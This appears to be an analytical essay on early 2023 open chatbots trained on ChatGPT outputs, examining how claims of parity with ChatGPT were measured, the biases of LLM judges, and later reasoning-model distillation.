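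Koala-Distill did slightly better than Koala-All on both halves. The difference was small and might not be significant, but even a tie would have been surprising, because Koala-All had trained on all of Koala-Distill's data plus, by the group's estimate, about twice as much other data. Geng and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT dialogues were so good that the other data added little. They suggested that one could train a good chatbot entirely on a larger model's outputs, as long as the prompts resembled those users would later write.

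I would put most of the weight on that condition, if only because the two versions differed in so many other ways.

Koala-Distill and Koala-All do not cleanly compare ChatGPT's text with human text, because people wrote 60,000 of the answers behind Koala-Distill, and an OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca data that only Koala-All received. The extra data in Koala-All was also a poor match for the test. About three-quarters of it came from the three sets of comparisons, which included the worse answer in each pair, and a quarter of it was summarisation. Adding it cut ShareGPT's share of the examples from about 26% to 6%. OpenAI had seen something similar with GPT-3, which did worse when trained on academic task collections than on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

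The group released its code, its test queries and a weight diff, which has been on Hugging Face since 6 April (Hugging Face, 2023). The instructions on Hugging Face's *Koala* page show that someone else then added the diff to a copy of LLaMA, also on Hugging Face, and posted the complete model along with compressed versions.

### GPT4All

Nomic AI released GPT4All a few days before Vicuna, probably on 28 March, judging by the edit history of its *GPT4All* (2023) page. Like Stanford, Nomic bought its answers from OpenAI, but it used the cheaper ChatGPT model and took its prompts from existing public collections.

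For *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues collected roughly a million answers from gpt-3.5-turbo between 20 and 26 March. The prompts came from part of Open Instruction Generalist, from programming questions on Stack Overflow, and from P3, a collection of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Removing failed and malformed answers left 806,199 examples. The group then dropped P3 because its prompts were repetitive and ChatGPT often answered them with a single word, which left 437,605 examples for training. Nomic advertised the model as trained on about 800,000 ChatGPT answers, and people kept repeating that figure, but it is nearly twice the number used to train the released model.

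The million answers cost $500, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Stanford had paid almost a cent per example a few weeks earlier. Nomic also spent $800 on computing, including several failed runs, and the work took about four days. The final run took eight hours on eight A100s and cost $100. If Nomic had counted only the data and the final run, as Stanford did, its total would have been $600, the same as Stanford's.

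Nomic saved memory with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of new ones. Xu and colleagues, who used it for Baize, write a layer of the model as

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output and $W_0$ is the original table of weights, which stays fixed. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With the setting Xu and colleagues chose, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The processors need to store corrections and running averages only for those. The result, a LoRA adapter, is a small file that works in combination with the base model.

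GPT4All's main attraction was that it ran on a laptop. LLaMA's smallest model takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. Nomic released a 3.9-gigabyte quantized version, which stores each weight in about 4 bits and so loses some precision. It came with ready-made programs for Mac, Windows and Linux. Willison (2023), in *gpt4all*, called it the easiest way at the time to get a LLaMA-based chatbot running on one's own computer.

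Nomic stated on GPT4All's launch page, *Demo, data and code to train an assistant-style large language model*, that it was not distributing a copy of LLaMA. It did not distribute the original file, but the 3.9-gigabyte download was a compressed LLaMA with Nomic's changes added, because a chatbot that runs by itself has to contain a whole model. LMSYS and the Koala group, by contrast, left users to find the base model themselves.

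Many of GPT4All's users wanted to use it commercially, but LLaMA's licence prohibited this. Nomic therefore repeated the training on GPT-J, an older open model without that restriction, according to a later paper also called *GPT4All* (2023). The new version, GPT4All-J, had extra training data, including poems, rap and short stories that ChatGPT wrote from templates.

### Baize and the reuse of Alpaca's data

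Xu and colleagues wanted conversations with several turns but considered ShareGPT a serious privacy and copyright risk, so they had ChatGPT write both sides. In each request, they gave it a question from Quora or Stack Overflow as the topic and asked for a complete dialogue between a person and an assistant. This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100.

Asking ChatGPT for the whole dialogue at once kept the price down, because the program did not have to resend the conversation for every turn, but it also made the answers short. For a later version, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's answers one at a time, and the average turn in the Quora dialogues grew from 36 words to 150. The first Baize model with 7 billion parameters took nine hours to train on a single A100, which would have cost at most about $36 at Stanford's rate.

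| Model | Date (2023) | Base | Teacher | Source of data | Size | Cost | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | LLaMA 7B | text-davinci-003 | Tasks invented by the teacher from 175 seeds | 52,002 examples | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | Demo, data, code |
| GPT4All | 28 March | LLaMA 7B | gpt-3.5-turbo | Prompts from public collections | 437,605 examples | $500 for data, $800 for processors | Data, code, LoRA adapter, 4-bit model |
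| Vicuna | 30 March | LLaMA 7B and 13B | ChatGPT | ShareGPT | About 70,000 conversations | $140 (7B) or $300 (13B) for training | Demo, code, weight diff |
| Koala | 3 April | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, plus human answers | ShareGPT, HC3 and five other sets | About 470,000 examples and comparisons | Under $100 for training | Demo, code, test queries, weight diff |
| Baize | April | LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B | gpt-3.5-turbo | ChatGPT talking to itself, plus Alpaca's data | 111,500 dialogues and Alpaca's examples | About $100 for data | Models, data |

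The costs are not strictly comparable, since only Nomic included its failed runs and nobody included wages.

Every model in the table drew on Stanford's work. Vicuna's training code extended Alpaca's. Koala and Baize both included Alpaca's data, and Baize later followed Vicuna in computing the loss only on the assistant's words. Nomic's laptop program was a modified copy of Alpaca C++, another project's software for running this kind of model on ordinary processors. Koala's demo ran on LMSYS's website, according to Hugging Face's *Koala* page. This borrowing helps explain how quickly the models were built. Nomic released a working chatbot eight days after its first requests to OpenAI.

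The teacher model was also easy to replace. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the day after Stanford announced Alpaca. In April, Baolin Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 write new answers to Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, as *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the resulting data, and *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists their model alongside Alpaca and Vicuna.

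LMSYS got GPT-4's answers from ShareGPT, whose users had started sharing their GPT-4 conversations as well, so it didn't have to query GPT-4 itself. For one experiment, it selected conversations with at least three turns by GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 groups by similarity and kept the most typical conversation from each. The resulting dataset had 4.8 million tokens, only slightly more than Alpaca's, but its answers were on average five times as long.

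## How was parity with ChatGPT measured, and do the measurements hold up?

The Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala teams each compared their model with one of OpenAI's, and each reported something close to a tie. All three called their tests preliminary, and they had no accepted method to follow. Open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key, so a judge has to compare two answers and decide which is better. Stanford used its own students to judge Alpaca, LMSYS used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna, and the Koala team paid crowd workers.

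### Alpaca's 90 wins to 89

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. The requests came from Self-Instruct's practical test set, which covers things like emails and social media. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The Alpaca team was "quite surprised" by the result and acknowledged that the test might be too small and too narrow.

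It was certainly small. If the 179 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval for Alpaca's true win rate is

$$0.503 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{179}} = 0.503 \pm 0.073$$

or about 43% to 58%. A model that really lost 55 times out of 100 could easily have produced this result. The students would have needed about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Independence is also a generous assumption, since the same five people made all the judgements and may have had similar tastes.

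LMSYS had a different objection, that the best chatbots could all answer these requests well, which made it hard for people to tell them apart.

Two months later, most of the Stanford group ran a larger test for *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). They combined 805 requests from five public test sets and hired 16 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. The workers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 only 40.7% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The two results aren't strictly comparable because both the requests and the judges had changed, but the first test was small enough to miss a gap this large about three times in ten. I would go with the larger test and conclude that Alpaca was somewhat worse than text-davinci-003, which is a different model from ChatGPT.

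### Vicuna's 90%

LMSYS wanted harder questions and had GPT-4 help write them. It chose ten in each of eight categories, including role play, coding, mathematics and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). GPT-4 then read two chatbots' answers to each question and gave both a score out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS added up the scores for each pair:

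| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna-13B's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The famous figure comes from the last row. Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and LMSYS advertised this as "90%* ChatGPT quality".

A ratio of total scores is a poor measure of how often a model wins. A chatbot that scored 8 on every question while ChatGPT scored 9 would have 89% of ChatGPT's total but lose every time. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the 80 questions, so ChatGPT won the other 44.

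Even a weak model also scores high on this scale. LLaMA, which had no fine-tuning and is bad at answering questions, scored 513, or 74% of ChatGPT's total, although the two scores come from different pairings. This makes 92% less impressive than it sounds.

Vicuna's own totals are a further reason for doubt. They range from 638 to 704 depending on the opponent, although the questions and, judging from LMSYS's description, Vicuna's answers were the same each time. That 66-point range is larger than the 55 points separating Vicuna from ChatGPT. GPT-4 seems to have marked each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it, so the totals do not measure quality in absolute terms.

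### Koala's ties

The crowd workers who compared Koala's two versions also compared the main version with ChatGPT, using the same 180 requests from Stanford's evaluation and 180 from real users. Geng and colleagues reported that Koala matched or beat ChatGPT in over half the cases.

"At least tied" is a forgiving measure because it counts every tie in Koala's favour. Suppose Koala had won 20% of the comparisons, tied 35% and lost 45%. Koala would have at least tied in 55% of cases, but ChatGPT would have done so in 80% and won more than twice as often as Koala.

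The choice of queries also affected the results. Crowd workers rated Koala and Alpaca about equally on Stanford's set, but on the real queries they preferred Koala nearly half the time and rated it at least equal in 70% of cases. Geng and colleagues pointed out that the real queries were more like Koala's training data. They had removed queries that closely matched a training example, but a similar style of conversation would still have helped Koala.

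Koala's makers also excluded coding questions and non-English queries from the set of real queries, because crowd workers could not judge those answers reliably. This was reasonable, but it removed coding, which small LLaMA models were bad at. Crowd workers may also miss factual mistakes that are stated confidently, a problem Koala's makers took up in their later critique.

### What can mislead a model used as a judge

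LMSYS's method became popular because it was cheap. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated that GPT-4 could judge answers to all 80 Vicuna questions for $2, while a person paid roughly the US minimum wage would cost $30. (This is a different Wang from the one who led Self-Instruct.) They also found that GPT-4's verdict depended heavily on which answer came first.

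GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to ChatGPT's on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's came first, but on only 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, even though the prompt from LMSYS included an instruction to ignore the order. ChatGPT was a worse judge and had the opposite bias, preferring Vicuna's answer on 2.5% of the questions when it came first and 82.5% when it came second. LMSYS's announcement describes a single prompt per question for each pair of models, so LMSYS apparently didn't check whether the order affected the results.

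The order of the answers mattered much less when one model was clearly better. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions in each order, and swapping the order changed only four verdicts. LMSYS's claim that Vicuna beat Alpaca is therefore much better supported than its claim about ChatGPT.

LMSYS examined its own method in June 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 24%. The simple remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

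Length bias is harder to deal with. LMSYS took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 pad them by adding a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two cases (8.7%).

That result makes GPT-4 look fairly resistant, but padding with obvious repetition is an easy test. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm, uses a GPT-4 model to compare a chatbot's answers to the 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for shorter or longer answers and compared them with its normal ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

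Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model being tested, $b$ is the baseline, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the answers, $\sigma$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi$ is how much length sways the judge. The tanh function makes each additional bit of length count for less. The last term allows for request $x$ being harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, one sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, as if the answers had been equally long.

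With this correction, the same change in instructions moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. The uncorrected 0.94 was already high, so a judge with a strong bias can still put a wide range of models in roughly the right order. Such a judge is much less useful for deciding whether two particular models are equal.

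Human judges also tended to prefer longer answers. The crowd workers in AlpacaFarm chose the longer one 62% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 55.1% of their comparisons against text-davinci-003, while ChatGPT won 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues thought ChatGPT probably scored lower because they had told it to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they did not take the result as evidence that their small model was better.

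A judge might also favour text like its own. In LMSYS's study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The study concluded that there was too little data to tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

For imitation models, the more relevant question is whether a judge favours models trained on answers from its own model family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same base model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then used those three models to judge the resulting "students". For each pair of judges, they measured how far the win rate a judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If one judge gave its student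 60% and the other gave that student 40%, the average would be 50% and the excess would be 20% of that average. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair and Mistral-7B as the student, the excess averaged 23.6%. With GPT-4o and LLaMA it was about zero, so the bias does not appear with every pair of judges.

Any preference GPT-4 had for related models probably did little to raise Vicuna's 90% score, because ChatGPT was at least as closely related to GPT-4 as Vicuna was and should have benefited too. Such a preference could have had more effect on the comparison with Google's Bard, where Vicuna was only 8.5 points behind. Li and colleagues measured an excess preference of just 2.8% when the judge came from an older generation of the teacher's model family.

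Finally, GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics, which LMSYS had noticed from the start. In a later test with ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Giving it its own solution as a reference cut the failures to three.

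### Does GPT-4 agree with people?

LMSYS defends using GPT-4 as a judge mainly by pointing out that it agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Most of the human judges were graduate students. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which together made up about a third of the comparisons. When these are included as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66% of the time and the humans agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

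Agreement also depended on how unequal the two models were, ranging from about 70% for the closest pairs to close to 100% for the most unequal. Vicuna and ChatGPT were fairly close, and Wang and colleagues found even lower agreement on the original 80 questions. Three of them judged the answers by hand, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict only 52.7% of the time. The individual researchers matched it 71.7% of the time on average, though that figure is raised by each having a vote in the majority. GPT-4's figure rose to 62.5% when it explained its reasoning before scoring and several scores were averaged across both answer orders.

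GPT-4 could tell a strong chatbot from a weak one about as well as a person could, but it was not good enough to show from 80 questions that two chatbots were nearly tied.

### Have newer judges got over these biases?

The measurements do not entirely hold up. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four models judge the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held all the summaries to a set length, the slightly longer one still won 57%.

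The order of the summaries then became the main problem. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. Letting the judges declare a tie and having them assess each criterion separately reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues found that the one model that both wrote and judged summaries did not prefer its own overall.

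The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. A smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), also suggests that the bias varies between models. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while the newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a result that could easily be chance.

### The same models on other questions

MT-Bench, which LMSYS introduced in its June 2023 study, has 80 questions written by people, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 can grade answers one at a time instead of comparing them, so their order can't affect the grade. The Vicuna model in this test had trained on more conversations than the original Vicuna.

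| Model | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Share of GPT-3.5's score | Share of ChatGPT's total in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 33% | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 57% | 84% |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 100% | 100% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are much wider on MT-Bench. Neither "80% of ChatGPT" nor "92% of ChatGPT" is the more fundamental figure, since both depend on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored.

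The gap also varied by subject. In head-to-head comparisons against all the other models in the study, Vicuna won 47.5% of its humanities comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%. A test with mostly general questions would make the two models look nearly equal.

*QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, reports some evidence in Vicuna's favour. Crowd workers who compared answers to the original 80 questions rated Vicuna above ChatGPT, at 984 to 916 on the Elo scale used in chess, which implies that Vicuna would win about 60% of the time. GPT-4 rated the two almost equal on the same questions. But on 953 requests from another collection, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT higher, at 1015 to 936, which implies that ChatGPT would win about 61% of the time. The original 80 questions seem to have been unusually favourable to open models.

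### What happened to the asterisk

In a note to its "90%*" figure, LMSYS attributed the result to "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and called for more rigorous evaluation. The asterisk appeared in both the headline and the text, so LMSYS wasn't hiding the caveat.

The Decoder ran the headline "Vicuna: GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT" without a caveat, though its article used the word "non-scientific" twice. Researchers adopted the percentage of ChatGPT's score as a standard measure. In May 2023, *QLoRA* reported that its best model, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on Vicuna's questions. The paper did average scores over both orders of the answers and give error margins. It also warned that it was unclear whether 8 out of 10 meant the same thing on different questions, and recommended comparing models' answers directly instead.

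By October, *Democratizing LLMs* (2023) was reporting scores as high as 103% of ChatGPT's. It justified the method by citing LMSYS's finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but it said this finding came from the Vicuna questions. LMSYS had measured it on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

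## Did training on ChatGPT's outputs pass on ability or only style?

High ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 could mean that an imitation model was nearly as capable as ChatGPT, or only that it sounded like ChatGPT. In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tried to determine which was true in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the best-known criticism of imitation models. All seven members of the Koala team, who had released their own imitation model less than two months earlier, worked on the paper with Charlie Snell.

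When they announced Koala, Geng and colleagues suggested that collecting better data might do more for open models than making them bigger. By late May they had changed their minds and thought the best way to improve open models was to build stronger base models. In the Koala announcement, they had already noted that the model made things up in a very confident tone, and wondered whether small models pick up the confident style of larger ones before they become as accurate.

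### Ratings against test scores

The researchers fine-tuned three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Most of their training text came from ShareGPT, which supplied about 50,000 conversations after cleaning. They added 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3 and 10,000 exchanges between people and ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat service. The requests varied widely, and even the most similar ones usually shared little wording. These averaged 8% on an overlap measure called BLEU, compared with 61% for an academic collection of similar size. The researchers trained on different amounts of this data, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, to see whether more of ChatGPT's text made a better model.

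About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which, and judged around 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good. The team had used the same lenient measure for Koala. But the ratings soon levelled off as the amount of training text grew, and so did ratings given by GPT-4.

The researchers then used three tests with answer keys: the MMLU exam, a set of programming problems called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia. Training on ChatGPT data did not improve the scores on any of them, regardless of the amount used, and some scores fell. Starting from a larger base model did help. GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in much more than size, so Gudibande and colleagues treated size as a rough stand-in for a base model's general quality.

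They also tried a much narrower kind of imitation. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. One of the ten asks who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-0*, and the answer is just "Masi Oka". The scores on Natural Questions were:

| Model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
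| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

For the larger model, narrow imitation closed

$$\frac{27-20}{31-20} \approx 64\%$$

of the gap to ChatGPT, and for the smaller one it closed 36%. Broad imitation widened the gap, from 11 points to 16 for the larger model and from 14 to 21 for the smaller.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one of ChatGPT's abilities is far more feasible than copying all of them. That seems right as a practical matter, but the narrow models probably didn't learn many new facts, because 6,000 trivia questions can cover only a small part of what could be on the test. The training more likely taught LLaMA to retrieve facts it already had and state them briefly.

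The test counts exact matches, so a model that has learned from ShareGPT to reply with a friendly paragraph could lose points even when its answer contains the right name. How much this explains is hard to say, partly because the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompts included worked examples. The description of the set-up gives three per prompt, which would have shown the model what form to use, but the caption of the results table gives none. If there were no examples, format could account for a good part of both the fall and the rise.

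### What the models copied

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. ChatGPT gives a slightly different answer each time, so they also compared its answers to the same request with each other to get a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
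| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

With the most training data, the imitation model used lists almost exactly as ChatGPT did, and 20 million tokens were enough for it to match ChatGPT's tone. But its accuracy on the tests stayed flat or declined as the training data increased.

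In one of the paper's examples, the imitation model copies ChatGPT's style but gets the content wrong. The question is how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning technique. Both models open with an overview, list several differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The imitation model says that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic, and the rest of its list is also wrong. A crowd worker who had never studied reinforcement learning could not easily tell which answer to trust. Gudibande and colleagues therefore recommended using expert judges and harder questions.

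### Why fine-tuning might add so little

They explain this by arguing that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They took this view from John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT. It is plausible given that Meta had trained LLaMA on at least a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as in the largest imitation dataset.

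On this account, a better teacher can even do harm. Suppose ChatGPT can name the actor who plays the medical examiner and LLaMA cannot. Training still rewards LLaMA for producing the name. LLaMA may memorise that one fact, but only the habit of naming somebody carries over to other questions, including those where it has not learned the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that it might be better to avoid training on answers that go beyond the student's knowledge. Their models' falling scores on Natural Questions fit this idea, although they did not test it separately from the effect of format.

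*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* acknowledges several limitations. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, which might have included some of the test questions and so made the gap between ChatGPT and its imitators look larger than it was. The study only fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers, but ChatGPT could also be used to rank a model's own attempts and train it by reinforcement learning. The study also used simple methods to collect data, and choosing requests that target the model's weaknesses might work better.

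Meta's largest LLaMA model had earlier gained more than five points on MMLU from a brief fine-tuning on instructions, so the finding that fine-tuning brings no improvement may depend on the data and the size of the base model. This is consistent with what Gudibande and colleagues wrote, that closing the gap "with current methods" would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or more capable base models.

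### From answers to reasoning

In June 2023, researchers at Microsoft described Orca, a LLaMA-based model with 13 billion parameters. They had prompted GPT-4 and ChatGPT to explain their answers, often step by step, and trained Orca on these explanations so that it could learn the reasoning as well as the answers. They reported that Orca did much better than Vicuna on difficult reasoning tests. Orca also had far more training examples than Vicuna, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference.

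The larger change came with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one, R1, largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 61.8% of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

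DeepSeek then did roughly what Stanford had done with Alpaca. It fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples written by R1 and used no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned R1, so the smaller models are not strictly imitation models, but they were trained only on text.

At about the same time, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, tried it with a teacher they did not own, Google's Gemini. The group included Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had worked on Alpaca. In *s1*, they collected 59,000 questions and had Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

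The table compares these models on AIME 2024, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning samples from a teacher | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | None | 47.0% | 55.0% |
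| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |

If the first row is the starting point, training on R1's text closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME. The figure is rough because DeepSeek may have started from a different version of Qwen. Style can't explain such a gain, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a confident tone doesn't raise the score.

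For the third row, DeepSeek trained the same kind of base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so it had to develop its own methods for solving problems. It scored well below the student model trained on R1's solutions.

The evidence from s1 is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the contest has only 30 problems. Qwen solved 8 of them, s1 solved 15 and Gemini solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues also made s1 think longer by having software add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. In one example, s1 first counts two Rs in "raspberry", then rereads the question after the "Wait" and finds the third. Adding "Wait" raised s1's contest score from 15 to 17, but s1 did not learn this technique from Gemini.

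Other groups have since come closer to the teacher. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter student trained by fine-tuning alone scored 79.2% on AIME, practically the same as R1's score. The student scored 65.7% on GPQA, almost six points below R1.

### When the style is part of the ability

Muennighoff and colleagues thought these results fit the idea that fine-tuning only brings out what a base model already has, though they might seem to refute it. In their view, Qwen had met so much reasoning in pretraining that the ability was already there, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the argument but relies on the same s1 model, so it adds no independent support.

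Better evidence comes from an experiment with wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They sorted the 48,000 attempts by whether the final answer was right and trained separate students on the two piles. If $A$ is a student's accuracy on mathematics tests, the students that saw only wrong answers kept

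$$\frac{A_{\text{wrong}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{base}}} = 94.7\%$$

of the improvement. They even got better at the very problems for which they had studied wrong answers. One 4-billion-parameter student went from about 13% to 34.6% on those, compared with 36.4% for its counterpart that had studied correct ones.

The variety of problems also mattered little. Training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts each. When Yu and colleagues trained two larger models only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight, the models improved almost as much as they did with a random selection. Since they had little to learn about the problems themselves, they seem to have learned to work through a problem in steps and keep going.

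Ability and style are harder to separate when a model copies a way of reasoning. Copying ChatGPT's lists and summaries makes a model's answer look better but no more likely to be correct. A model that learns to split up a problem, check a result and try another approach also does more work before answering, and each step can build on what it has already written. In the longest reasoning samples that Yu and colleagues used, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were especially common. These words are stylistic in one sense, but they also mark the points where a model reconsiders.

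However, copying the outward form isn't always enough. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves or keep second-guessing and never reach an answer. How the teacher produced its reasoning also matters. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students whose teacher solved the problems itself with students whose teacher was shown the answers first. The second group scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A teacher that knows the answer tends to state it early and then justify it, so the student gets a correct text that doesn't show how to find the answer. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

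A genuine attempt that goes wrong may therefore be better training material than a correct answer with reasoning made up to fit it. In Yu and colleagues' data, "wrong" meant only that the final answer was wrong, which a single arithmetic slip can cause even when most of the reasoning is sound.

### How much of the 2023 conclusion survives

The claim that the base model matters most has held up well. DeepSeek fine-tuned six models on R1's samples. Among those built on Qwen, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the contest, the 7 billion model scored 55.5% and the 32 billion model scored 72.6%. Size was not the only factor, since a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion.

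Training current base models on long reasoning improves more than style, at least for mathematics and programming. The earlier claim that broad imitation improves little except style was a fair summary of LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT conversations. Both the base models and the data have changed since 2023, and the results so far don't show how much each change contributed.

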